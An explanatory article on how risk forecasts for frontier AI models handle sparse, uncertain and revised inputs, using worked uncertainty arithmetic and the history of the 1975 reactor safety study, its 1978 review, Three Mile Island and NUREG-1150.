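# How risk forecasts for new frontier AI models respond to sparse, uncertain and later-revised inputs

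## How a risk forecast depends on its inputs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. A risk forecast for such a model estimates the probability of serious harm from it, or how much harm to expect from it in a year. Forecasters mostly consider cyberattacks and biological or chemical attacks by people who get help from the model, and loss of human control over the model itself. They need the estimate before release or soon after, when hardly anyone has used the model.

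*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the methods for forecasting AI risk to nuclear and aerospace engineers of the mid-twentieth century, who broke a possible disaster down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. That works where engineers can list most of the ways a machine may fail, but nobody can make such a list for a system that takes on almost any request. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for its signatories to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement yet on what the state of the art is.

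A risk model is a forecaster's reasoning written out as a calculation that combines several inputs into a probability or an expected amount of harm. An input, also called a parameter, is any number or judgment that goes into the calculation. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call for two parts: a scenario, which lays out the causal steps from a source of risk to an actual harm, and an estimate of how likely and how severe that harm is. They object to the habit of reporting an AI model's test scores as if these measured risk. A high score on a hacking test is only one input, because the risk also depends on who would use the AI model, against whom, how often, and whether the defences would hold.

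Inputs have three common defects. An input is poorly constrained if the evidence allows values that differ by a large factor. It is sparse if the forecaster estimates it from very few or no observations. It is revised if somebody corrects or replaces its value after a forecast has used it. Sparse inputs are usually poorly constrained too, but an input can be poorly constrained even when data are plentiful. For instance, reactor analysts can count component failures in long maintenance records, but they often cannot tell whether a recorded fault would have stopped the component from doing its job in an accident.

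### From three ranges to one

Suppose that a forecaster wants to know how many successful attacks a year to expect from people who use a new model. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple:

events a year = capable actors × attempts per actor a year × chance of success = 10,000 × 0.001 × 1% = 0.1

That is ten attempts a year and one success in ten years. The forecaster is unsure of all three inputs and gives each a 90% interval, a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The number of actors may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction (3,300 to 30,000), yearly attempts per actor by a factor of 10 (0.0001 to 0.01), and the chance of success by a factor of 3 (0.33% to 3%).

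Each input follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. An estimate is therefore as likely to be too high by a factor of 3 as too low by the same factor. This distribution suits quantities that cannot be negative and that people misestimate by multiples. With it, propagation (carrying the inputs' uncertainty through to the result) takes only a few lines.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The half-widths of the three ranges become ln 3 = 1.10, ln 10 = 2.30 and ln 3 = 1.10. If the inputs are independent, so that an error in one tells nothing about errors in the others, their variances add, and therefore so do the squares of the half-widths:

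1.10² + 2.30² + 1.10² = 1.21 + 5.30 + 1.21 = 7.72

The square root of 7.72 is 2.78, and e to the power 2.78 is about 16, so the 90% interval for the result extends a factor of about 16 either way, from 0.006 to 1.6 events a year. This is wider than the range of any single input, but much narrower than the factor of 90 from multiplying 3, 10 and 3, because independent errors partly cancel.

Most of the forecast's width comes from uncertainty about attempts, which contributes 5.30 of the 7.72 in this sum, or about 69% of the variance of the logarithm. The other two inputs contribute about 16% each. The widest range has a disproportionate effect because the ranges are squared before they are added. Learning the exact number of capable actors would reduce the factor of 16 only to 13, whereas learning the exact figure for attempts would reduce it to 4.7.

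### Mean and median

The median of the result is still 0.1, so the true rate is as likely to be above 0.1 as below it. The mean is higher because the upper end of the 90% interval is 1.5 above the median, while the lower end is less than 0.1 below it. For a lognormal quantity, the mean equals the median times e to the power σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. On the log scale, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median. That distance is 2.78 here, so σ is 2.78 / 1.645 = 1.69, and the mean is 0.1 × e^1.43, or about 0.42. A forecaster who reports 0.42 also assigns an 80% chance to the true rate being lower.

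Both figures are valid, but the choice between them can change the verdict. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, covers such matters in its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017). PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's name for a large risk model. Many of the limits that the NRC applies to such models are limits on the mean. This is reasonable, because the mean is the figure needed to add up expected harm over many plants or years. But a limit on the mean also makes the verdict depend on how uncertain the analyst is.

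Now suppose a good survey of attackers narrows the range for attempts from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 and leaves its median at 0.001. The sum of squares falls to 3.62, the range of the result shrinks to a factor of 6.7 either way, and the mean falls from 0.42 to about 0.20. The mean falls because one input is better known, even though no best guess has changed. With a limit of 0.3 expected events a year, the model would have failed before the survey and passed after it.

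Better research does not always make a technology appear safer, because surveys do not always confirm the old median. If the original range for attempts accurately reflected the forecaster's uncertainty, the forecaster can calculate in advance how each possible survey median would change the mean. The mean falls in about 73% of the possible outcomes and rises in the rest, reaching 1.5 or more in one outcome in twenty. Averaged over all outcomes, it is still 0.42. For the mean to stay at 0.42 after the survey, the survey median for attempts would have had to be 0.0021, about double the old one. Better knowledge therefore usually lowers the mean modestly but occasionally raises it a lot, so a run of reassuring revisions does not rule out a large increase.

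When a forecast multiplies its inputs together, a revision that doubles every value in any one input's range also doubles the forecast's median, its mean and both ends of its range. The input with the widest range still deserves the most attention, because a later correction to it by a factor of five or ten would not be surprising.

Forecasts often give the probability of at least one event instead of the expected number of events. For a known rate, that probability is 1 − e^(−rate), which is 9.5% for a rate of 0.1. Even someone who knew the rate exactly could not predict which year the attack would come. Reactor analysts call this randomness aleatory uncertainty. Ignorance of the rate itself is epistemic uncertainty. Averaging the formula over the forecaster's whole range for the rate accounts for both, and gives 20% before the survey and 15% after it. The probability changes less than the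 mean does because a year with five attacks adds no more to it than a year with one.

| Assumptions about the inputs | Median | 90% interval | Mean | Chance of at least one event in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values, no uncertainty | 0.1 | none | 0.1 | 10% |
| Independent, attempts within a factor of 10 | 0.1 | 0.006 to 1.6 | 0.42 | 20% |
| Independent, attempts within a factor of 3 | 0.1 | 0.015 to 0.67 | 0.20 | 15% |
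| Fully correlated, attempts within a factor of 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 to 9 | 4.2 | 28% |

### Inputs that rise and fall together

The last row of the table assumes that the three inputs are fully correlated rather than independent. When one is at the top of its range, the others are too, so their errors don't cancel. The half-widths therefore add, 1.10 + 2.30 + 1.10 = 4.50, which corresponds to a factor of e^4.50, or 90. The mean grows tenfold, to 4.2 events a year, even though each input is as uncertain as before.

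Full correlation is an extreme case, but there are plain reasons to expect some correlation. A model that turns out to be more useful to attackers than its tests suggested would increase the number of people capable of an attack, lead more of them to try, and improve their chances of success. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of inputs, the range is a factor of 42 either way and the mean is 1.3. Inputs can also be negatively correlated. If attackers who try less often are more careful, they may succeed more often, and a correlation of −0.5 between attempts and success alone narrows the range to a factor of just under 10. A forecaster who has not considered dependence therefore cannot know even the direction of the error. Jackson and colleagues report that simpler models of cyber risk often treat their inputs as independent or nearly so, and Touzet and colleagues make the same criticism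 of published work on quantifying AI risk.

Two inputs can also be dependent because the forecaster estimated them from the same data, even if there is no causal link between them. Any error in the data then affects both estimates, which the NRC calls the state-of-knowledge correlation. For example, an accident might require two pumps of the same make to fail. If the analyst has one estimate of the failure probability for both pumps, uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, the mean probability of a double failure is about seven times the result of multiplying the two means as if the pumps had separate estimates. An AI risk model would have the same kind of dependence if it drew several of its inputs from one benchmark or one panel of specialists.

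Modellers can represent dependence between inputs with a Bayesian network or a copula. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, with a probability for each state of a quantity given the states of those it depends on. A copula describes how strongly quantities move together without changing the range of each. Both tools require estimates of the strengths of these links, for which data are usually as sparse as for the other inputs.

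### Simulation, and finding the input that matters

Few risk models simply multiply three lognormal inputs. When a model has branches, sums or thresholds, the short formulas above no longer work, and analysts use Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer draws a random value from each input's distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. Analysts sort the results to find the median and the 90% interval, and average them to find the mean. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), an established framework for cyber risk, uses this method with factors much like those in the example: how often attackers act, how vulnerable the target is, and how large the loss would be.

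For the example, a simulation would reproduce the factor of 16 and the mean of 0.42, but the mean would need more draws because a few very high values account for much of it. Runs of 1,000 draws would commonly give means from about 0.36 to 0.47, and it takes roughly 100,000 draws to settle the second decimal. More draws remove only this sampling noise. They add no observations, so the result still reflects the forecaster's ignorance about the inputs. Touzet and colleagues therefore overstate the method when they write that Monte Carlo simulation can compensate for scarce data, although their own table of methods lists the problem as "garbage in, garbage out".

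A forecaster with a simulated range still wants to know which input to blame for its width. Sensitivity analysis is the general name for measuring how much the result, or its uncertainty, depends on each input. The simplest form varies one input at a time and holds the others at their medians:

| Input varied over its 90% interval | Events a year |
|---|---|
| Capable actors, 3,300 to 30,000 | 0.03 to 0.3 |
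| Attempts per actor, 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Chance of success, 0.33% to 3% | 0.03 to 0.3 |

The table ranks the inputs correctly and anyone can check it, but it has two weaknesses. First, no row comes near 1.6, the upper end of the full interval, because reaching it takes more than one high input at once. Second, if the analyst varies every input by the same small percentage, as people often do, the three inputs of a product look equally important, since a 10% change in any of them changes the result by 10%. The attempts input stands out because its value could plausibly be far from 0.001, so the analyst has to vary each input across the range that the evidence allows.

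The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, does this for all inputs over their full distributions:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result and X is the input of interest. E[Y | X] is the average result when X is fixed at a given value and all other inputs vary. The numerator is the variance of that average over the distribution of X, and the denominator is the total variance of Y. The index is therefore the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of X. For the logarithm of the event rate, the index is 69% for attempts and 16% for each of the other inputs, which matches the shares found earlier.

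Without the logarithm, the indices for the event rate are very different. Attempts score 37% and the other two inputs about 3% each. The remaining 56% comes from interactions, where several inputs are high together and multiply. The share of uncertainty an input explains therefore depends on the scale, and any claim about that share needs to specify which scale it uses. The logarithmic scale measures how many factors of ten the forecast could be off by, while results on the natural scale mostly reflect the worst cases. The indices are also harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, because learning one input then gives information about the others. Analysts have alternatives for such difficulties, including the Borgonovo and Shapley measures.

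### Inputs to which no distribution can honestly be given

So far we have assumed that the forecaster can assign probabilities to the possible values of an input. For attempts per actor, nobody may know enough to do that. A forecaster might be willing to say only that the number lies between 0.0001 and 0.01, without saying which values in that range are more likely.

The usual solution is to spread the probability evenly over the range, but this makes an assumption about which values are likely. An even spread over the values from 0.0001 to 0.01 puts about 91% of the probability above 0.001 and gives a mean of 0.005. An even spread over their logarithms puts half the probability above 0.001 and gives a mean of 0.0021. Either spread can seem to assume nothing, but the resulting forecasts differ by a factor of more than two.

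An interval bound avoids pretending to know more about the number of attempts than the evidence supports. The forecaster runs the model once with attempts at the lower end of their range and once at the upper end, letting the other two inputs vary as before. The mean is 0.016 events a year in the first run and 1.6 in the second. The forecaster reports both means and explains that they differ because of the assumed number of attempts. If a limit lies outside this range, such as 3 events a year or 0.01, the forecaster can tell whether the mean exceeds it without knowing more about attempts. If the limit lies inside the range, the decision depends on an input about which nobody has evidence, and reporting a single mean of 0.42 would hide this.

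But bounds widen quickly when combined. With bounds on all three inputs, the result runs from 0.001 to 9, a factor of 90 in each direction, the same as full correlation gave. The upper end combines the worst value of every input, and if the inputs are independent, the rate exceeds 9 only about once in 260 times. Decision-makers who see only the upper end will overreact, and those who see the full range may ignore it because it is so wide. It makes sense to use bounds only for the one or two inputs that warrant them. Some proposals for AI avoid precise figures altogether. Touzet and colleagues describe one that sorts harmful scenarios into coarse bands of likelihood and severity, on the grounds that rare and new events do not support anything finer.

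### When the count is zero or one

Most of the inputs that matter for forecasting catastrophe are sparse because the events are rare, and for a new AI model the count of relevant events is often zero. Dividing zero events by the number of trials gives an estimated rate of zero, which is not credible. The rule of three gives an upper bound instead. If the true probability of an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/n once n is larger than about 30. For example, 300 trials with no events are compatible with an event rate of up to about 1%.

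Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no trial has yet shown. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, set its sample at 1,250 patients partly because seeing no liver events in that many would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But about 16 liver events were expected in a group that size from causes other than the drug, so the study also included a comparison group. A count of zero is informative only when the background rate is close to zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing such evidence, recommends asking of any report of no events how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many people they followed for how long. The same questions apply directly to a developer's statement that it has seen no misuse of a model.

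A forecaster can also misuse the bound by entering it as the best guess. Because the bound is the highest rate that is plausible given the data, this will usually overstate the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes this paradox in drug safety, where the rule can overestimate the frequency of a side effect that nobody has observed.

Atwood (2014) reviews how engineers can make a best guess at an event rate after seeing zero events. They can borrow data from similar equipment, which often gives more accurate answers, or break a system into parts that have failed before. Reactor analysts have also long asked specialists for numbers, a procedure called expert elicitation. When none of these sources is available, the standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, a starting distribution designed to carry as little information as possible. It adds half an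 event to the count, so the estimated rate is (events + 0.5) / (n + 1).

With this formula, the first success roughly triples the estimate. After 300 trials without a success, the estimated rate is 0.5/301, or 0.17%. If the next trial succeeds, it rises to 1.5/302, or 0.50%. In the worked example, with ten attempts a year, that success raises the forecast from 0.017 to 0.05 events a year. The second success multiplies the estimate by about 1.7, and the eleventh by only 1.1.

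The size of the jump depends on which figure the forecaster reports. One event raises the 95% upper bound from 3.0/n to 4.7/n, a factor of 1.6, but it raises the mean by a factor of 3 and the median of the distribution by a factor of 5. The 90% interval also narrows sharply. Its two ends differ by a factor of nearly 1,000 after no events, 22 after one event and about 10 after two. The example's range for the chance of success, three times down and three times up, is close to the width after two events. So a forecaster who claims to know a rate within a factor of 3 either way claims about as much knowledge as two observed events would supply. This comparison is a useful check on numbers that come from judgment alone.

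A forecaster who had almost no information beforehand is right to triple a forecast after a single event. A forecaster who finds that jump absurd must have had other reasons to think the rate was low, and could have included them in the starting distribution before the event.

### A wrong formula

The range of a factor of 16 covers only how far the result could be off because of errors in the inputs. It doesn't account for the possibility that multiplying three numbers is the wrong calculation. The NRC distinguishes parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the inputs, from model uncertainty, which exists where there are several ways to model something and none is clearly more correct than the others. Touzet and colleagues draw a related distinction between estimation error, which more data can reduce, and approximation error, which comes from the model's simplified form and remains no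 matter how much data is collected.

In their illustration, a simple model gives every phishing attempt (a message that tricks someone into giving away access) the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Real attackers learn from their failures. If attackers in the worked example learned enough to make each year's chance of success 1.5 times the previous year's, the model with learning would predict 1.3 events over five years, while the model with a constant chance would predict 0.5. Better data on the first year's success rate would not help anyone choose between the two models.

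Analysts handle doubt about the formula less formally than they handle uncertain inputs. In principle they could weight the rival models and average their results, as a few large nuclear studies have done. According to the NRC, analysts typically pick one model, and its guidance then calls for checking whether credible alternatives would change the decision. For a well-understood component, the profession may have settled on a consensus model, which settles the choice for practical purposes. AI forecasters have no such consensus. The NRC also acknowledges that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the labels suggest. An analyst could make the attackers' learning rate a fourth input with its own range, which would turn a doubt about the formula into a doubt about a number. Analysts can do this only for alternatives that someone has thought of.

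### Harms that the model leaves out

The example covers only one route to harm. If the same AI model opens a second route that the forecaster has not included, the forecast is too low by that route's whole contribution, and no range around the first three inputs will show it. The NRC calls this completeness uncertainty. When analysts know what they have left out, they can show that it is impossible (an avalanche in a desert) or put an upper limit on its contribution. For omissions that nobody has recognised, the NRC relies on safety margins, which means building the plant stronger than the calculation requires. In AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not take even the first step of systematically listing the ways people could misuse their systems.

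*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this problem and sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who works from history alone estimates the frequency of a type of catastrophe by dividing the number of past events by the years of observation. If that type has never happened, the estimate is zero, and the usual formula for its variance also gives zero, so the analyst finds no risk and no uncertainty.

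They propose imagining catastrophes routinely. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The organisers add the estimate to the total, and the first group writes the next story. They base this on an exercise that US insurers already carry out under the federal terrorism insurance programme. In one case, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind direction specified. Nothing like it has ever happened, but insurers can still price it because the scenario specifies what burns, who is nearby and how far the material drifts.

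How much does an analyst miss who skips the exercise? Carpenter and colleagues write the error in expected yearly loss as

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

where λ is the yearly frequency of the imagined catastrophe, ξ its average cost, and π the chance that the analyst would have taken it into account anyway. Take a catastrophe that comes once in fifty years and costs 5 billion dollars, and an analyst with a one-in-four chance of having thought of it. The error is −0.75 × 0.02 × 5 billion, an underestimate of 75 million dollars a year. With several omitted catastrophes the errors add, and every one of them points downward. The analyst's estimate also has too little variance, so it looks more certain than it should. The gap is largest in the early rounds of speculation and shrinks if the unsystematic analyst gradually catches on.

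The formula measures distance from the speculators' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' figures for a catastrophe that nobody has seen, and show that if these errors average to zero, they widen the estimate without shifting its mean. But a vivid story could lead a whole panel of underwriters to overestimate, and speculation would then push the forecast too high. Carpenter and colleagues discuss this possibility separately as hyperanxiety. Their argument that omission biases expected loss downward still holds, since leaving out a real danger can only lower the total. However, the amount to add back for omitted dangers is another poorly constrained input.

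Neither calculation covers the third group, the events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who has worked through a long list of imagined disasters may come to feel that few remain, and may allow less for unimagined events than an analyst who never started a list.

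## The 1975 reactor safety study and its error bounds

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, forecast a catastrophe that had never happened. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. Their main question was how often a power reactor's core would melt, since only a melted core can release large amounts of radioactivity.

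By then, US plants of the relevant kind had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The team estimated a rate of 1 in 20,000, about 300 times lower, so nearly all of the reassurance came from its calculation rather than the operating record.

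Earlier attempts had not got that far. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor) polled experts on how likely such an accident was. The Commission put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year, but conceded that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. By 1972 defence and space engineers had better methods, but these had tended to give failure rates too low to match common experience.

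### From a power cut to a melted core

Rasmussen's team began with event trees. An event tree starts from one failure and branches at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Its probability is the chance of the first failure multiplied by the chance of each later step, given the failures before it.

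One of their sequences starts when a plant loses power from the grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay, and pumps have to carry that heat away. For the pressurised-water reactor that the team studied in detail, the core melts if the backup cooling also fails and power does not return in time:

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 a year

The first number, taken from experience, is how often a plant loses outside power, about once in five years. The second is the chance that the auxiliary feedwater system, the backup cooling, then fails. The third is the chance that the grid stays down for more than about an hour. Their product is about 1 in 170,000 a year.

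There were too few recorded failures of backup cooling to estimate the second number directly, so the team used a fault tree. A fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. For example, the emergency systems need both alternating current to drive them and direct current to control them. If each supply has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing the emergency systems is close to the sum, 0.002. But alternating current is lost only if both the grid and the diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies their chances of failing. The tree keeps branching until it reaches parts for which failure records exist.

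Multiplying the probabilities is safe only if the analyst accounts for faults that disable several things at once (common-cause or common-mode failures). With the grid working, the backup cooling in this plant failed about 4 times in 100,000 demands. Without the grid, it failed nearly four times as often, largely because its electric pumps then needed the diesels and the plant shared one diesel between two reactors. An analyst who missed this dependence would have estimated the sequence's frequency at 1.6 in a million per year instead of 6 in a million.

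### Borrowed data and a factor of five

A few hundred reactor-years of operation had produced too few failures of most pumps, valves and pipes to estimate how often they fail, so the team took most of its failure rates from coal and oil power stations, chemical plants and other industry. Specialists then raised the rates and widened the ranges for parts that would have to work in radiation and hot steam.

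For most parts, the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. The team treated the ranges as lognormal and propagated them by Monte Carlo simulation. The summary gives an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way for the nuclear probabilities overall, which puts the core-melt figure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

The team added up the probabilities of the many ways a core melt can happen, and such a total can be better known than many of its parts. If ten independent sequences are equally likely and each probability is uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, their total is uncertain by a factor of only about 3. But if the ten share their errors, because they rely on the same failure data or the same mistaken assumption, the total remains uncertain by the full factor of 10. A narrow range for the total is therefore justified only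 if the team found the dependencies between sequences.

One input changed before the study was finished. The team had judged, without a calculation, that fires were unlikely to cause a large release. In March 1975 a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and disabled much of its cooling equipment. The team then calculated a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year that such a fire would melt a core, which was 20% of the total from all other causes. Adding this would have raised the estimate from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 17,000, but the team left the total unchanged because it considered this only a small increase, within the existing uncertainty. It is more worrying that the team had dismissed other causes on similar grounds.

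### What the 1978 review found

The study drew so much criticism that in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, a mix of earlier critics, defenders and people who had taken no side. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bounds were too narrow, but declined to replace the factor of 5 with a better number.

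One reason was that the team had in places derived a whole distribution from a few data points without carrying the extra uncertainty through the rest of the calculation. It had also studied only two reactors in detail, one pressurised-water and one boiling-water, and applied the results to 98 others. Many reactors lacked the automatic pump shutdown that cut the risk of one kind of melt tenfold in the boiling-water reactor it studied.

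Lewis and colleagues were less troubled by the study's use of lognormal curves and expert judgment, both of which had drawn much criticism. They thought most of the curves, even the badly fitted ones, were unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three. They defended expert judgment by arguing that racetrack odds are also opinions and match the results remarkably well over time. They wanted the team to label its judgments as such, and to take extra care where nobody had relevant experience, as with the rupture of a reactor vessel.

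Lewis and colleagues were harsher about a procedure called smoothing. The study's team had sorted accidents by the size of the release, then moved 10% of each category's probability into the next larger category and 10% into the next smaller, in case it had misclassified some accidents. This raised one category's probability from less than 1 in a million a year to 6 in a million. Smoothing made reactors look slightly more dangerous, and Lewis and colleagues remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had made them look safer.

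### The control rods

The best-known mistake concerned failures with a common cause. The team was estimating the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the reactor core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of all three failing is 10⁻⁴ cubed, or 10⁻¹², if rods fail independently, but 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶, if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three.

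The team did not know where between these two figures the truth lay, so it took the square root of their product:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

This is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Lewis and colleagues objected that the lower figure was absurd, because nobody believed the rods were fully independent, and that nothing justified treating the upper figure as its symmetric counterpart. An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times the logarithmic midpoint. The result depended almost entirely on the team's choice of average, and the error range did not reflect that choice.

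By 1978 the study's estimate could also be compared with an actual failure. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found that the entire rapid-shutdown system did not work. One failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience is a rate of 0.0015 a year. If monthly testing leaves such a fault in place for two weeks on average, the system will be out of order about 6 times in 100,000 when the reactor needs it, which is four to five times the study's figure. A single event is weak evidence, but like the criticism of the formula, it suggested that the study's figure was too low.

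The study treated earthquakes the same way, but they received far less attention. The team put the chance that moderately strong shaking would disable two safety systems at 10⁻⁶ if the systems failed independently and 10⁻³ if they always failed together. It again took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 3 × 10⁻⁵. It finally estimated the chance of a core melt caused by an earthquake at 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, with a range of a factor of 10 either way. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that earthquakes, fires or accidents started by people were as unimportant as the study suggested.

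### What the critics kept

Lewis's group nevertheless called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. The study gave the most complete picture available of how reactors might fail, and its trees were useful for ranking dangers even where the absolute numbers were doubtful. One member, Frank von Hippel, dissented in part. He doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the rate of core melts was far below the limit set by experience, because the study might have missed too many accident sequences.

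The method identified a serious but reducible risk in the pressurised-water reactor. Two check valves in series kept high-pressure water out of pipes that could not withstand it. If one valve failed open, nobody would notice, and if the second then failed, the pipes would burst outside the containment building. The team estimated the chance of this accident at 4 in a million per year and found it was the main contributor to the largest releases. Testing the valves separately every month would make it about 20 times less likely. Lewis and colleagues report that by 1978 the problem had already been dealt with at the reactors concerned.

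Others disagreed about whether the study's estimate was too high or too low, but agreed that its error bounds were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the study's mean was too high, most likely by a factor of 12, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The firm had helped to quantify the study's trees, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem with the error bars. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen himself agreed that the uncertainty was greatly understated.

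The loudest complaint was about the summary, which far more people read than the calculations. The summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. According to the NRC's history, some officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove reactors safe through such comparisons. Lewis's group found that the summary did not adequately convey the uncertainty or the full consequences of an accident.

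In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It kept the method but did not issue a new estimate or a wider range.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

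A leak through a stuck valve behaves much like a small break in a pipe, and Rasmussen's team had ranked small breaks as the largest contributor to core melts in its pressurised-water reactor, at about 2 in 100,000 a year. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC still gave too little attention in its research and regulation to small leaks, disturbances that force a shutdown, and human error, all of which played a part in the accident. They had also said that Rasmussen's study might overstate the risk, partly because it did not credit operators for improvising, as operators had at Browns Ferry, but at Three Mile Island the operators made things worse.

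US plants had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was 2%. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it was about 10%. An early accident was therefore unlikely by the study's figures, but it did not prove them wrong.

How far one accident should have moved the forecast depends on the width of the range beforehand, so bounds that are too narrow also make a forecaster learn too little from an accident. A forecaster who believed the factor of 5, and updated on one melt in 400 reactor-years by Bayes' rule, would have moved from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 8,000. One who started from the same median but allowed a factor of 30 either way would have moved to about 1 in 1,600.

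### NUREG-1150

The NRC published its full replacement for the 1975 study, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), in 1990. It covered five plants, including Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the two that Rasmussen's team had studied. The analysts now carried uncertainty through the whole chain, from component failures to the release of radioactivity. Each run of that chain took so much computing that they could do only a few hundred.

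They used Latin hypercube sampling, which McKay, Beckman and Conover had published in 1979, to get the most out of so few runs. For 200 runs, the analyst divides each input's distribution into 200 slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and randomly combines the values of the different inputs into 200 sets. Exactly two of the 200 values for each input always come from its top 1%, whereas ordinary random draws have a 13% chance of including none. The method covers each input's range more evenly, but the analyst still has to get the ranges from another source.

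Neither records nor experiments answered many questions about melting cores, such as how much pressure a containment building can take, so the analysts used formal expert elicitation. They chose a panel of specialists for each question, trained them to express uncertainty as probabilities, and gave them the evidence. The specialists prepared their own analyses, discussed them together, and then each gave a probability distribution separately. The analysts averaged these distributions with equal weights and recorded the reasoning. This process was much more formal than the 1957 poll, and modellers of AI-assisted cyberattacks now cite it as a precedent. After critics of the 1987 draft objected to its handling of expert judgment, the staff redid much of that work.

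Peer review was also more formal. The NRC planned to use the results in its policy on severe accidents, so in June 1989 it set up a special committee of American and foreign specialists to examine the methods and conclusions.

The table compares the two studies with the US operating record. "Internal" failures begin with the plant's own equipment or staff, or with a loss of grid power. NUREG-1150 counts core damage, a slightly broader category than a core melt.

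| Estimate | Median per reactor-year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1975, core melt overall | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 |
| 1990, Surry, internal failures | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 7,700 |
| 1990, Peach Bottom, internal failures | 1 in 530,000 | 1 in 2.9 million to 1 in 77,000 |
| 1975, earthquakes only | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1990, Surry, earthquakes only | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 2.6 million to 1 in 2,300 |
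| US record, one melt in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 1,300 |

For internal failures at Surry, the new range is no wider than the one Lewis's group had called too narrow, though fifteen years of extra data and analysis may have justified that. For earthquakes, the new median is about 150 times the old one and lies far above the old range. Complete dependence between the safety systems would have raised the 1975 figure to only about 3 in 10 million for a plant on firm ground, so most of the change came from estimates of how often the ground shakes hard and how much shaking the equipment can take. The 1990 result also depended on whose earthquake frequencies the analysts used. The figure in the table uses those from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, while the electricity industry's gave a median for Surry of about 1 in 160,000.

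### The operating record

The range in the last row of the table, which uses the Jeffreys prior, overlaps with the 1975 range. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of core melts in 5,000 reactor-years was 0.25 and the chance of at least one was 22%, so one melt is not enough to distinguish that rate from 1 in 4,000.

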